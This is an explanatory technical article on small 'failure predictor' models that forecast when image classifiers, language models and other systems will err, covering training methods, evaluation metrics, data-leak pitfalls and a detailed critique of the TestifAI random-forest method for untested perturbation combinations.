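# Predicting when a model will fail with a second, smaller model

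## What a failure predictor is and how its accuracy is measured

A failure predictor, also called a meta-model or assessor, is a machine learning model that predicts when another model, the primary model, will make mistakes. The primary model may classify photographs, answer questions or write software. The failure predictor learns from a record of the primary model's past successes and failures. For each new case, it gives a score, usually the probability that the primary model will get the case wrong. Most failure predictors are far smaller than the primary model, and many use only a few features of each case.

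An operator can use the score to withhold a doubtful answer, pass the case to a person or a stronger model, or skip an expensive run that will probably fail. The primary model's average accuracy is little help with these decisions because it does not show which cases the model gets wrong. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two imaginary self-driving systems. One detects every pedestrian by day but often misses them at night. The other has higher average accuracy but fails at random. The first is safer because its driver knows when to take over.

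### The training recipe

The builder first runs the primary model on inputs with known correct answers. These inputs should be new to the primary model, because a model gets most of its own training examples right, which would leave few failures to learn from. The builder often adds copies with perturbations, which are controlled changes that should leave the correct answer unchanged, such as blur on a photograph or a typo in a question. Perturbations are usually graded by severity level, from 0 (no change) to 5. The perturbed copies provide more failures and help the builder see how failure depends on conditions.

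Next the builder marks each result right or wrong. If the task allows degrees of success, the mark can be a number, such as the share of an image's pixels that the primary model labelled correctly. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes predicting such a number as a regression problem. The builder then represents each case as a set of features, trains the second model to predict the marks from those features, and tests it on held-out cases, which were not used in its training.

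*Reject Before You Run* (Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. The task was data wrangling, which meant converting messy text such as dates, names and e-mail addresses into a standard format after zero to ten worked examples in the prompt. An output counted as right only if it matched the target text exactly. For each piece of text in the prompt, 54 automatically computed features recorded details such as whether it contained an "@" or began with a digit. Further features gave the number of worked examples and the size and type of the primary model. Because some features described the primary model, a single failure predictor, trained on about 194,000 results, could cover four versions of GPT-3 and 22 Google models. Given a random success and a random failure from the GPT-3 part of some 38,000 held-out results, it could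 tell which was which about 92% of the time, without running GPT-3 on either.

A failure predictor can be trained on a different error measure from the one it is meant to forecast. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) trained failure predictors on the errors of models that estimate numbers, such as house prices. They generally forecast squared error better by training on a logistic error, which levels off for very large mistakes, and then converting the forecast to squared error. They attribute this to squared error giving great weight to a few huge misses, which are mostly due to chance and so offer little to learn from.

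### Decision trees, random forests and linear classifiers

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about single features. For an image classifier, the first question might be whether the blur is above severity 3, and the next whether the image is dark. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, and the predicted probability of failure is the share of training cases in that leaf that were failures. Starting from the top of the tree, the training algorithm tries each feature and cut-off, keeps the question that best separates failures from successes, and repeats the search within the two resulting groups. A person can read and check a small tree, but a large one tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, and changing a few training cases can change its shape.

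A random forest reduces this instability by averaging many trees. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the cases, and at each question the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features. The trees therefore make different errors, which partly cancel out. Zhou and colleagues used a forest of 100 trees, with each subset containing half of the features.

Gradient boosting also combines trees, but builds them one after another, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones. It remains a common choice because it takes little computation to run. *EarlyEval* (2026), a method for reducing the computation needed to test AI agents, uses two boosted ensembles to judge unfinished runs, one trained on signs of success and the other on signs of failure. Judging the runs with a language model instead would use up much of the computation that stopping them early is meant to save.

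A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Logistic regression is the most common kind here. It turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

The x's are the features, the w's their weights and b a constant. A linear support vector machine computes the same weighted sum, but its training sets the weights to keep the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the nearest training cases.

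These classifiers have different weaknesses. A linear classifier cannot express that blur matters only in dark images unless the builder supplies a feature that combines blur and darkness, whereas a tree can express this with two splits. However, trees do not extrapolate trends beyond their training data. If a tree is trained only on severities 0 to 3, it makes the same prediction for severity 5 as for severity 3, all else being equal. Logistic regression would continue the trend, which may or may not be right.

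### What the predictor reads

A predictor that uses only the input can flag a likely failure before the primary model runs. One that uses the primary model's output, such as the confidence attached to an answer, can work only after the model finishes. Other predictors use internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and answer. This requires access to the network's internals, which companies that sell a model as a service usually do not give.

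Some of the terminology follows this division. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use "assessor" for a model that predicts a result in advance and "verifier" for one that checks it afterwards. The *PredictaBoard* benchmark allows predictors that read the input or the activations it produces, but not those that read answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a predictor trained on answers could be misled by persuasive wrong ones, and that running the primary model on an input it will get wrong wastes computation.

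Early failure predictors relied mostly on the primary model's input. Biometrics specialists already used the quality of a fingerprint image to predict whether a match would succeed, and *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) proposed doing the same across computer vision. Its system, ALERT, described each image by 14 generic features, such as colour and texture, and trained a support vector machine on the primary model's past performance. Zhang and colleagues tested ALERT on programs that label the regions of an image, find vanishing points or rate how memorable a picture is, using half the images for training and half for testing. ALERT did better than chance on all of them. Where the primary model had its own confidence measure, that measure often did better than ALERT, and adding the two scores together improved on both. *Towards Transparent Systems*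 (Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh, 2014) used a form of logistic regression over named image attributes to write "specification sheets" of likely failures that lay people could follow.

*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) applied failure prediction to a drone that navigated a forest with a single forward camera. During data collection, a stereo camera supplied the true distances to the trees. The vision system's accuracy on each image was the share of possible flight paths it correctly judged to be clear or blocked. A neural network extracted features from the image and recent motion, and a linear support vector machine turned them into a failure score between 0 and 1. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following its path and moved sideways or up and down until its view improved. With this safeguard, it flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot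 had to step in. In this study, the input-based predictor beat the vision system's own uncertainty estimate, but with two stacks of neural network layers it was not a small model.

In the GPT-3 study, by contrast, GPT-3's own probabilities separated successes from failures slightly better than the random forest did (0.929 against 0.916, where 1 is perfect). So a predictor that never sees the answer can predict failure almost as well as the primary model's own confidence does. Whether it does better seems to depend largely on how well that confidence tracks errors. Daftry and colleagues tested three depth-estimation methods, and the least accurate method's own uncertainty was barely better than chance at flagging errors.

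The name "assessor" comes from Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed's *Training on the Test Set* (2022). They define an assessor as an estimate R̂(r | π, μ) of the probability that a system with description π gets result r on problem μ, and propose that every deployed AI system come with one.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

Suppose a primary model handles 1,000 cases and fails on 50 of them, so its base rate of failure is 5%. A failure predictor flags 40 of the 50 failures, along with 95 cases that the primary model gets right.

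| | Primary model fails | Primary model succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

If a model fails on 50 of 1,000 cases, and a predictor flags 40 of those failures but also 95 of the successes, the predictor is right in 895 cases, or 89.5%. A rule that always predicts success is 95% accurate, but it is useless because it never catches a failure. The rule scores higher because the predictor's 95 false alarms outnumber the 40 failures it catches. Only 40 of the predictor's 135 alarms, or about 30%, are right, but that figure also depends on the base rate of failure. If 500 of the 1,000 cases failed, and the predictor still caught 80% of failures and raised a false alarm on 10% of successes, 400 of its 450 alarms would be right.

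AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) describes it as the fraction of failed–successful pairs that a predictor ranks correctly, meaning that the failure gets the higher failure score. Ties count half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs, and the alarms alone give an AUROC of 0.85. The rule that always predicts success scores 0.5, because every pair is a tie. An AUROC pooled over many tasks can still be high for a predictor that only recognises hard tasks. Shi and Assunção, who study coding agents, therefore also compute it within tasks, counting only pairs in which two different models attempted the same task.

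AUROC looks only at the order of the scores. If an operator wants to act on the probabilities themselves, those have to be right too. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of failure, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A lower score is better. If the predictor in the example assigns a probability of 1 to the 135 flagged cases and 0 to the rest, its Brier score is 0.105. If it assigns 0.30 to the flagged cases and 0.01 to the rest, the score falls to 0.038, although it flags the same cases.

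Like accuracy, the Brier score depends on the base rate. In the example, a predictor that gives every case a 5% chance of failure scores 0.0475, better than the overconfident version of the useful predictor. In the GPT-3 study, the random forest had a much better Brier score for a tiny Google model that was right only about 5% of the time (0.022) than for the largest GPT-3 (0.125), but its AUROC was worse (0.636 against 0.917). The low Brier score mostly reflects how easy it is to predict failure for a model that nearly always fails.

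Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, it is right in a share p of the cases where its confidence is p. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a predictor is from perfect calibration. Predictions are sorted into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and the ECE is the average gap between the mean predicted probability and the observed share of failures in each bin, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. A predictor with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. In the example, the predictor that gives every case a 5% chance of failure has an ECE of zero, but it cannot identify which cases are more likely to fail.

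An accuracy-rejection curve shows what the operator gains by acting on the scores. It plots the primary model's accuracy on the cases kept against the share rejected as likely failures. In the example, accuracy is 95% with nothing rejected. Rejecting the 135 flagged cases (13.5%) leaves 865, of which 855 are right, so accuracy rises to 98.8%. Rejecting cases at random would leave it at about 95%. The 2014 ALERT paper plots nearly the same curve, with the share of cases kept on the horizontal axis. Pacchiardi and colleagues also use the curve to report the largest share of cases the operator can keep without exceeding a tolerable error rate, such as 5%. They prefer this to scoring the predictor alone, because a primary model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless.

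Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a mistake. Zhang and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer, took away half a point for a wrong one and gave nothing for a rejected case. Under this scoring, the primary model in the example gets 925 points if it answers everything and 850 if it skips the flagged cases. Skipping them loses 95 points from correct answers and saves only 20 from the 40 wrong ones. Rejection raises the score only if the penalty for a mistake exceeds about 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues found large gains from rejection, up to seven times the points, but they had set the threshold for a correct result so that 35% of images counted as failures.

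### What "held-out" can mean

All these figures measure performance on held-out cases, and the same predictor can score very well or poorly depending on how those cases differ from its training data. The table lists the kinds of test roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Train on blurred photographs, test on other photographs with the same blur |
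| Severity levels | Train on blur at severities 1 to 3, test at severity 5 |
| Combinations | Train on blur alone and noise alone, test on images with both |
| Perturbation types | Train on blur and noise, test on fog |
| Tasks | Train on one set of exam questions, test on a different benchmark |

The order is only a guide. Failures under mild fog may be easier to predict than failures under extreme blur, and failures at a severity between two seen in training are easier to predict than failures at a severity outside that range. Researchers call a test out-of-distribution when its tasks, benchmarks or perturbation types are absent from the training data.

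Even a "new perturbation type" has to be defined carefully, because a predictor trained on one kind of blur has learned a good deal about the others. Guillory and colleagues therefore grouped similar perturbations together, so that the test types were "unseen in both style and magnitude". They predicted a classifier's accuracy on a whole set of unlabelled images, rather than its success on each image. Their best method measures how far the classifier's average confidence falls between familiar and new images, then uses linear regression to estimate the drop in accuracy.

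The method was trained on artificial changes such as noise and blur. Its estimates of accuracy were off by 3.9 percentage points on average when the test used other artificial changes. The error was 5.0 points on natural changes, such as sketches or video frames in place of ordinary photographs, and 38.9 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs collected to make image classifiers fail.

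The harder tests also changed which method looked best. One method uses Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in the network's internal features. It tied for first place on new artificial changes, but on natural changes it failed to beat the crudest baseline, which takes the classifier's average confidence as its accuracy and was off by 9.2 points. Researchers have not settled on a best method since. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a later comparison of such methods, found that the four with relatively good results worked on four different principles.

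The target of the prediction must also stay out of the training data. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) points out that some earlier work predicted a model's benchmark score from a sample of the questions, but counted those same questions towards the score. A predictor that had seen every question would therefore be perfect by construction. The paper's own tests use separate questions whose results the predictor never sees.

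### When copies of one original fall on both sides

Perturbed copies create a less obvious leak. Suppose a photograph shows a dog half hidden behind a sofa, and the primary model gets it wrong at every severity of blur. If the severity-2 copy is in the training data and the severity-3 copy is in the test data, the failure predictor can get the test copy right by recognising the photograph, without having learned anything about blur. Its score on new photographs will then be lower.

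With a random split, a test copy is nearly certain to have another copy of the same photograph in the training data. With six copies of each photograph, one for each severity from 0 to 5, and 80% of all copies going to training, the chance that none of the other five is in the training data is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. How much this leak inflates the result depends on the predictor's features. A predictor given only the severity level cannot recognise a photograph, but one given the image or the primary model's activations may do so easily.

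The remedy is to split the data by original input, so that all copies of an input land on the same side. The same applies when several primary models have answered the same question, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Zhou and colleagues kept all attempts at a data-wrangling problem on one side of the split, regardless of which model made them or how many worked examples the prompt contained. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, with up to 255 primary models per dataset, split by instance identifier, and Shi and Assunção grouped coding-agent runs by the software issue the agents were trying to fix.

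Video has the same problem even without deliberate perturbation, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Daftry and colleagues split their 60,000 images into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for validation, keeping whole stretches of the drone's footage together. They noted that random sampling would have made the training data more representative of the test data, but thought their split was more realistic for a robot that has to fly through places it has not seen.

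## A random forest that predicts accuracy under untested combinations of perturbations

Images from a car's camera may be affected by darkness, blur and a faulty video signal all at once. Testing the primary model under each condition separately takes little compute, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) ran primary models under one or two perturbations at a time and trained a random forest to predict their accuracy under three or four. The forest's training data covered the same perturbations, severity levels and inputs, so only the combinations were new.

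### The test space

Each perturbation in TestifAI has six severity levels, from 0 (off) to 5, so three perturbations give 6³ = 216 settings and four give 6⁴ = 1,296. The random forest learns to predict the share of test inputs that the primary model gets right at a given setting.

| Perturbations switched on | Settings, three perturbations | Settings, four perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
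| 1 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 75 | 150 |
| 3 | 125 | 500 |
| 4 | – | 625 |
| Total | 216 | 1,296 |

The primary model runs only on the settings in the first three rows, which make up 91 of the 216 settings (42%) or 171 of the 1,296 (13%), and the forest predicts its accuracy on the rest. Arif and colleagues call this partial model tomography, after the technique of reconstructing an object from lower-dimensional views of it. The share of settings the model has to run on shrinks as the number of perturbations grows. With ten perturbations, 1,176 of about 60 million settings have at most two switched on.

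The method assumes that pairs of perturbations reveal most of what happens in larger combinations. Software engineers have long made a similar assumption in combinatorial testing, which looks for faults that appear only when several conditions occur together. According to NIST, the US standards institute, one or two conditions cause most software failures. Progressively fewer failures require three or more conditions, and none it has seen requires more than six. But NIST warns that testing all pairs is not enough.

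Testers usually test the pairs with a covering array, a short list of settings in which every pair of values occurs at least once. For TestifAI's space of 216 settings, 36 would be enough. But most of those 36 would have all three perturbations switched on, so a drop in accuracy would not show which pair was responsible. Covering arrays are designed to find failures, whereas TestifAI has to measure how much each perturbation and each pair lowers accuracy, so it uses all 91 settings with at most two perturbations switched on.

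### Multiplying the separate accuracies

If perturbations acted independently, a second model would be unnecessary, because we could multiply the accuracies measured under each perturbation alone. Arif and colleagues give an example in which accuracy is 0.9 with contrast at severity 2, 0.8 with scale at severity 4 and 0.7 with blur at severity 2. Accuracy would then be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the first two together and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 with all three.

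To check for independence, they propose comparing the 75 measured pairs with the products of the single results, using a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / (r(1 − r)/N)

Here r is the accuracy that multiplication predicts for a pair, r̂ is the measured accuracy and N is the number of inputs. Each term is the squared gap between r and r̂ divided by the variance expected from chance alone. Under independence the terms average about 1, so the sum over 75 pairs should be near 75 and would exceed 96 only about one time in twenty. If the pair with a predicted accuracy of 0.72 scored 0.70 on 10,000 inputs, that pair alone would add about 20 to the sum.

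With so many inputs, the test would reject independence even over gaps too small to matter. It also treats the results for different pairs as unrelated, although they come from the same images. Even if every pair passed, three perturbations together could still interact, though Arif and colleagues think this is unlikely in realistic cases. They report no results from the test.

A simpler flaw in the multiplication rule is that it counts the primary model's ordinary errors once for every perturbation. YOLOv11, one of the primary models in the study, is 82.2% accurate on unaltered images. If three perturbations had no effect, its accuracy would still be 82.2% with all three combined, but the rule would predict 0.822³, or 55.5%. Multiplying the accuracy on unaltered images by the fraction of it that remains under each perturbation would fix this.

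With this correction, the rule fits some published averages closely. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four vision-language models questions about photographs, after altering the photograph, the wording of the question or both. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, was right 71.47% of the time with no alteration and 69.38% of the time with one. The corrected rule predicts 67.35% with both, and the measured figure was 67.28%. For the other three models, the predictions are also off by less than 0.2 percentage points.

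This is weak evidence for independence in TestifAI's setting. The alterations were mild, so adding the two losses fits just as well (67.29%). A typo in a question is also less likely to interact with a blurred photograph than a second change to the same photograph would be.

### How the forest makes its predictions

The forest is meant to learn the interactions that multiplication misses. Each row of its training data corresponds to one image under one setting and contains the three severity levels and whether the primary model was right. With 10,000 images and 91 settings, there are 910,000 rows, none of which contains information about the image itself. The forest takes the three severity levels and returns a probability that the primary model will be right.

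The forest has 100 trees, but they vary much less than those of an ordinary random forest and are probably nearly identical. Arif and colleagues trained every tree on all the rows and let it consider every feature when choosing each question. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier*, which they used, trees built this way differ only where several questions are equally good.

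Early stopping reduces the computation needed for the 91 measurements. The primary model works through the inputs in batches of 100 and stops when accuracy has changed by less than 0.005 from batch to batch over a window of three. Accuracy on 100 inputs can only change in steps of 0.01, so the published algorithm, taken literally, stops only when consecutive batches have identical scores. Identical scores in a row are more likely when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, which may help explain why early stopping reduced computation much more on some benchmarks than on others.

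### Results on five benchmarks

Arif and colleagues tested the method on four image tasks and one language task. For each task, they built the 216-setting space from the first three perturbations in the table and added the fourth for the larger space. The last column gives the share of primary-model runs that the method avoided in the smaller space, compared with testing every setting on every input.

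| Task | Primary model | Clean accuracy | Perturbations | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 98.4% | brightness, zoom, motion blur; shear | 73% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.7% | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression; contrast | 62% |
| Objects in driving scenes | YOLOv11 | 82.2% | translation, scale, contrast; brightness | 73% |
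| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | CNN-SE | 97.6% | darkening, codec error, Gaussian blur; exposure | 83% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | RoBERTa | 91.2% | synonyms, typos, contractions; punctuation | 58% |

Skipping the settings with three perturbations saves 58% on every task, and early stopping accounts for the rest. Early stopping saved nothing on the question pairs, but testing all 216 settings on that task took about 47 hours, so a 58% reduction is still useful.

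To measure the forest's errors, Arif and colleagues also ran the primary models on every setting. Over 90% of the forest's predictions for the 216 settings were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. All of the predictions for CIFAR-10 and the question pairs were within 5 points.

These figures include the 91 settings in the forest's training data, for which it can repeat an accuracy it was given. If just under 10% of all predictions were off by more than 0.1, and all of those were for unseen settings, then about 17% of the predictions for unseen settings were off by that much.

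A harder test uses the 27 settings in which all three perturbations are at severity 3 or above. None of these settings was in the training data. Arif and colleagues compared the predicted and measured average accuracy across all 27, and the largest error on any benchmark was 0.109. Predictions for individual settings may have been further off, because overestimates and underestimates cancel in an average.

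The paper's headline figure is an aggregate error below 7%. The error can't be that low in every region, since it reached 10.9 points in the harshest one. If the figure is an average over all 216 settings, including the 91 measured settings lowers it. If the error on those 91 were zero, an overall error of 7 points would mean an average error of about 12 points on the 125 unmeasured settings.

Arif and colleagues also asked whether settings with few perturbations switched on make better training data than a random selection. They trained forests on between 10% and 100% of the settings, either adding settings in order, starting with those that had the fewest perturbations, or drawing them at random, and repeated each experiment ten times. The ordered forests had lower squared error with much less data, and for most benchmarks they needed only 20–30% of the settings to predict well. Each forest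 was tested on the settings missing from its training data. For the ordered forests, these were the settings with the most perturbations, where accuracy was lower and more variable, so the comparison probably did not favour them.

When the forest trained on the same percentage of settings, its squared error was lower with four perturbations than with three. Arif and colleagues attribute this to having more training data, since 10% of the settings is about 130 in the larger space and 21 in the smaller. When they trained only on settings with at most two perturbations, the average error was comparable to that in the smaller space. The 20–30% figure is less impressive in the larger space than it sounds, because it means training on at least 259 settings. Only 171 settings have two perturbations or fewer, so the forest had also trained on some with three.

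The test was not fully held-out either. Arif and colleagues chose the forest's configuration by comparing its predictions with actual results for three perturbations at once, although it was supposed to predict such results without access to any of them. They describe these results as a validation set, but then report errors over the whole space. The effect may be small, because they list only four settings of the forest and three numbers give it little to overfit, but a user who had tested only single perturbations and pairs could not have tuned it this way. Combinations of four are a cleaner test because they were not used in the tuning.

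### Why the forest can overstate accuracy

A tree predicts by averaging past outcomes, so it cannot predict an accuracy below the lowest in its training data. *Progression* (2024) compared four methods in simulations on data well outside the training range, and the ordinary random forest did worst every time. The same property is useful in *ForeCal* (2024), a method for adjusting a classifier's confidence, because it keeps predictions between 0 and 1.

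In TestifAI, each severity level is within the range the forest was trained on, and only the combination is new. The forest may still overstate accuracy because of how its trees split the data, though this is an inference that Arif and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose a tree's splits have isolated the cases where scale and blur are both switched on. No training case has more than two perturbations switched on, so contrast is at 0 in all of these cases, and the tree cannot split them by contrast. From then on, it makes the same prediction whether contrast is at severity 0 or severity 5.

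In the example above, accuracy under independence was 0.504 with contrast, scale and blur together. The paper mentions no limit on the size of the trees, and scikit-learn's default is to grow them fully. A fully grown tree would give this setting the measured accuracy of one of its three pairs:

| Pair the tree falls back on | Predicted accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast and scale | 0.72 | 0.216 |
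| Contrast and blur | 0.63 | 0.126 |
| Scale and blur | 0.56 | 0.056 |

All three predictions are too high because each leaves out one perturbation that lowers accuracy. The last row is the most likely outcome, since a tree tends to split first on the perturbations that affect accuracy most and leave out the mildest. Adding more trees would not help if they are nearly identical, and averaging the three predictions would still give 0.637.

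The reported errors do not show whether this happened. Arif and colleagues define the error as predicted minus measured accuracy, which makes a positive error an overestimate, but then describe positive errors as underestimates. The error of 0.109 in the harshest region could therefore be an overestimate or an underestimate, or they may have reported only its size.

The sizes of the errors suggest that any overstatement depends on the task. On CIFAR-10 and the question pairs, where every error was within 0.05, a third perturbation cannot have lowered accuracy much beyond what the first two did. The chart of accuracy losses extends only to 0.3 for the question pairs, even with four perturbations, but to 0.9 or more for the image tasks. Ignoring a perturbation adds little error to the forest's prediction when that perturbation barely affects accuracy, or when two others have already reduced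 the primary model to guessing.

Errors were larger and more variable for the digits and the traffic signs. Arif and colleagues say this is because the "multiplicative effect" of combined perturbations becomes less predictable as severity rises. A forest that does not use the third factor in a multiplication would also do badly in these cases.

Two findings suggest that the bias was not severe overall. In preliminary experiments, multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks without this limitation, were about as accurate as the forest. Forests trained on the simplest settings also did better than those trained on random ones, even though the random selections included combinations of three. But the paper does not compare the forest with the corrected multiplication rule, so it is unclear how much the forest improves on a calculation that needs only the 15 single-perturbation results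 and the clean accuracy.

Arif and colleagues recommend testing some of the larger combinations when a user suspects that three perturbations interact in ways that pairs do not reveal. This reduced the error in their experiments with four perturbations.

### Failure rates and individual failures

The forest gives every input under a given setting the same score. If it predicts an accuracy of 0.7, it does not identify which 30% of inputs will fail, and its AUROC within that setting is exactly 0.5. An operator can use the forest to help decide under which conditions to rely on the primary model. Withholding individual doubtful answers requires a predictor that scores each input.

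TestifAI lets users request the average accuracy over a region of the test space, such as all settings with zoom above 2, or those with brightness at 5 and blur at 1. The average gives every setting equal weight, so it will match accuracy in actual use only if all those combinations are equally common. Severe blur in near-darkness, for example, may be much rarer than either alone.

An average can be exactly right and still hide important failures. Wan and Wang give an example with four requests. A model gets the first and second right when the image is altered, and the first and third right when the question is altered. When both are altered, it might get the first and third right, or the second and third. Its accuracy is 50% either way, but in the second case it fails on the first request, the only one it got right under each alteration alone.

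Such failures were common. Wan and Wang altered 1,500 image-question pairs with five kinds of image change and five kinds of text change, each at four strengths, giving 400 combinations per question. For each model, they then selected the questions it had answered correctly both unaltered and under all 40 single alterations. For Qwen2.5-VL, 28.7% of these questions failed under at least one combination, although only 0.5% of the individual runs failed. The figures for Qwen3-VL were 25.8% and 0.4%. The failures were concentrated on particular questions, so an accurate forecast of the average would not have shown how many questions were at risk.

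Testing only the most severe combinations still missed some failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed under at least one weaker combination. One reason is that Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a weaker text alteration could change different letters from a stronger one.

Knowing only the settings still helped in choosing what to test. Wan and Wang ranked the combinations by how often they had caused failures in three other models, then tried them in that order on new images. Like TestifAI's forest, the ranking contained no information about individual questions. Within 25 attempts per question, this order found about 80% of the vulnerable questions for both Qwen models, compared with 65–68% when starting with the strongest combinations and 53–57% when using covering arrays.

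### Perturbations outside the test space

A combination of perturbations may also damage an input so badly that nobody could say what the right answer is. A wrong answer then reveals little about the primary model. TestifAI relies on the user to choose sensible perturbations and severities, but Arif and colleagues suggest adding a measure of input quality. For images they used the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the statistics of altered and unaltered images and is higher when the altered ones look less realistic. For text they used BERTScore, which estimates how much of the original meaning remains.

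They then trained a second forest on settings with at most two perturbations to predict these quality scores in the larger space. Its average error was near zero on three benchmarks and about 0.1 on the digits and traffic signs. A user could set TestifAI to leave out settings with a poor predicted score, but choosing the cut-off takes judgement. In the driving scenes, images with a KID of up to about 0.06 generally looked valid. On CIFAR-10, images with the same KID could be recognisable or unrecognisable. Adding up the severity levels is not a substitute for KID, since two driving images with the same total of 10 had KIDs of about 0.04 and 0.09. The more realistic image had four perturbations and the other had three.

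The forest also cannot predict failures under types of perturbation that the user left out. A forest trained on darkening, codec errors and blur has no feature for fog, so the study does not test it on new types. The study uses only four types for each benchmark, which is a small selection. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, has 42 types of image corruption at three severities and seven more that are either on or off. Applying them one at a time takes 133 settings. Testing every pair of the 42 graded types, as TestifAI's method requires, would add 7,749 more.

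## Tree ensembles that watch a classifier's outputs and inputs

TestifAI's forest requires the operator to know which perturbations are present and how severe they are. Data reaching a deployed classifier rarely come with that information or with the correct answers. For example, a software update might start recording weights in grams instead of kilograms, and nobody might notice until customers complained. Around 2020, researchers built two failure predictors for this situation from ensembles of trees. One uses the classifier's outputs on a batch of data to forecast its accuracy on that batch. The other, the Risk Advisor, uses each input's features to score the risk that the classifier will fail on it.

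### Forecasting the accuracy of a batch

Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues (2019) outlined the batch method in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models*. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2020) developed it in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data*. "Black box" means that the method needs the primary model's outputs but not its internals, so it also works on models rented through a cloud service.

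The user first lists errors likely to occur in the data, such as missing values. A program introduces these errors into held-out data with known answers and runs the primary model on each corrupted copy. For each copy, it records the primary model's accuracy and a summary of the model's output probabilities. A second model then learns to predict the accuracy from the summary. It can predict accuracy on new data without the correct answers, and it raises an alarm if the predicted accuracy is too low.

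The Spanish bank BBVA has published an implementation called *PerformancePredictor*. By default, it summarises the outputs with every fifth percentile from 0 to 100, 21 in all, and trains a forest of 15 trees. Each corruption of the held-out data gives one training example, so a user who lists 40 corruptions has 40 examples, even if the data contain a million records.

A fault might delete half of the income figures used by a classifier that predicts whether borrowers will repay. Many of the classifier's probabilities would then move from near 0 or 1 towards the middle, raising the low percentiles and lowering the high ones. If this pattern accompanied lower accuracy in the forest's training data, the forest will forecast lower accuracy.

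Engineers could instead check the inputs for unusual values. *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, by Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, points out that such checks raise false alarms over changes in features that the classifier ignores. They also miss small changes that matter, such as deliberate misspellings that get past a filter for adult language.

Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann tested the method on a range of datasets, classifiers and error types. They found its forecasts reliable in most cases, and better than several alternatives even when the data contained errors the user had not listed. BBVA, however, recommends the method in its documentation when the user knows in advance how the inputs are likely to change, and warns that it cannot detect every drop in accuracy.

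This method misses some drops in accuracy because it always gives the same forecast for two batches with the same percentiles. Suppose a classifier relies on one number that is positive as often as it is negative, and a fault reverses its sign. Every output of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and vice versa. If the outputs were symmetric around 0.5, their percentiles stay the same, but accuracy could fall from 90% to 10%.

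Like TestifAI's forest, this one cannot forecast an accuracy below the lowest in its training data. If the listed errors never pushed accuracy below 70%, a drop to 40% may still set off an alarm, but the forecast will be at least 70%.

BBVA's program can reduce the guesswork by comparing the held-out data with unlabelled data from actual use and adding corruptions that imitate the differences. *Performance and Failure Cause Estimation for Machine Learning Systems in the Wild* (Liu et al.) also aims to identify the cause of failures. Its second model runs alongside a deployed system and uses features the system saves during normal operation. Liu et al. had in mind household devices such as the Amazon Echo Show, whose failures are difficult to collect and analyse.

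### Batches and single inputs

Forecasting the accuracy of a batch is easier than predicting single failures because chance errors cancel out. If a primary model has an independent 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 inputs, it will usually fail on between 81 and 119 of them, so a forecast of 90% accuracy will usually be right to within two percentage points. For a batch of 100, the margin grows to about six points. But like TestifAI's forecasts, a batch forecast does not show which inputs will fail.

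Systematic errors do not cancel out. If a failure predictor sets every probability of failure five points too low, its accuracy forecast will be five points too high for a batch of any size. Its AUROC will not change, so a predictor can rank individual inputs well and still forecast accuracy badly. New conditions often produce systematic errors, because a missing column or a faulty camera affects many inputs in the same way.

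### How the Risk Advisor scores an input

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021) presented the Risk Advisor in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*. The user does not have to list likely errors. The Risk Advisor trains on the primary model's own training data, with each example marked by whether the primary model got it wrong. This avoids collecting new labelled data, but usually provides fewer mistakes to learn from than new data would.

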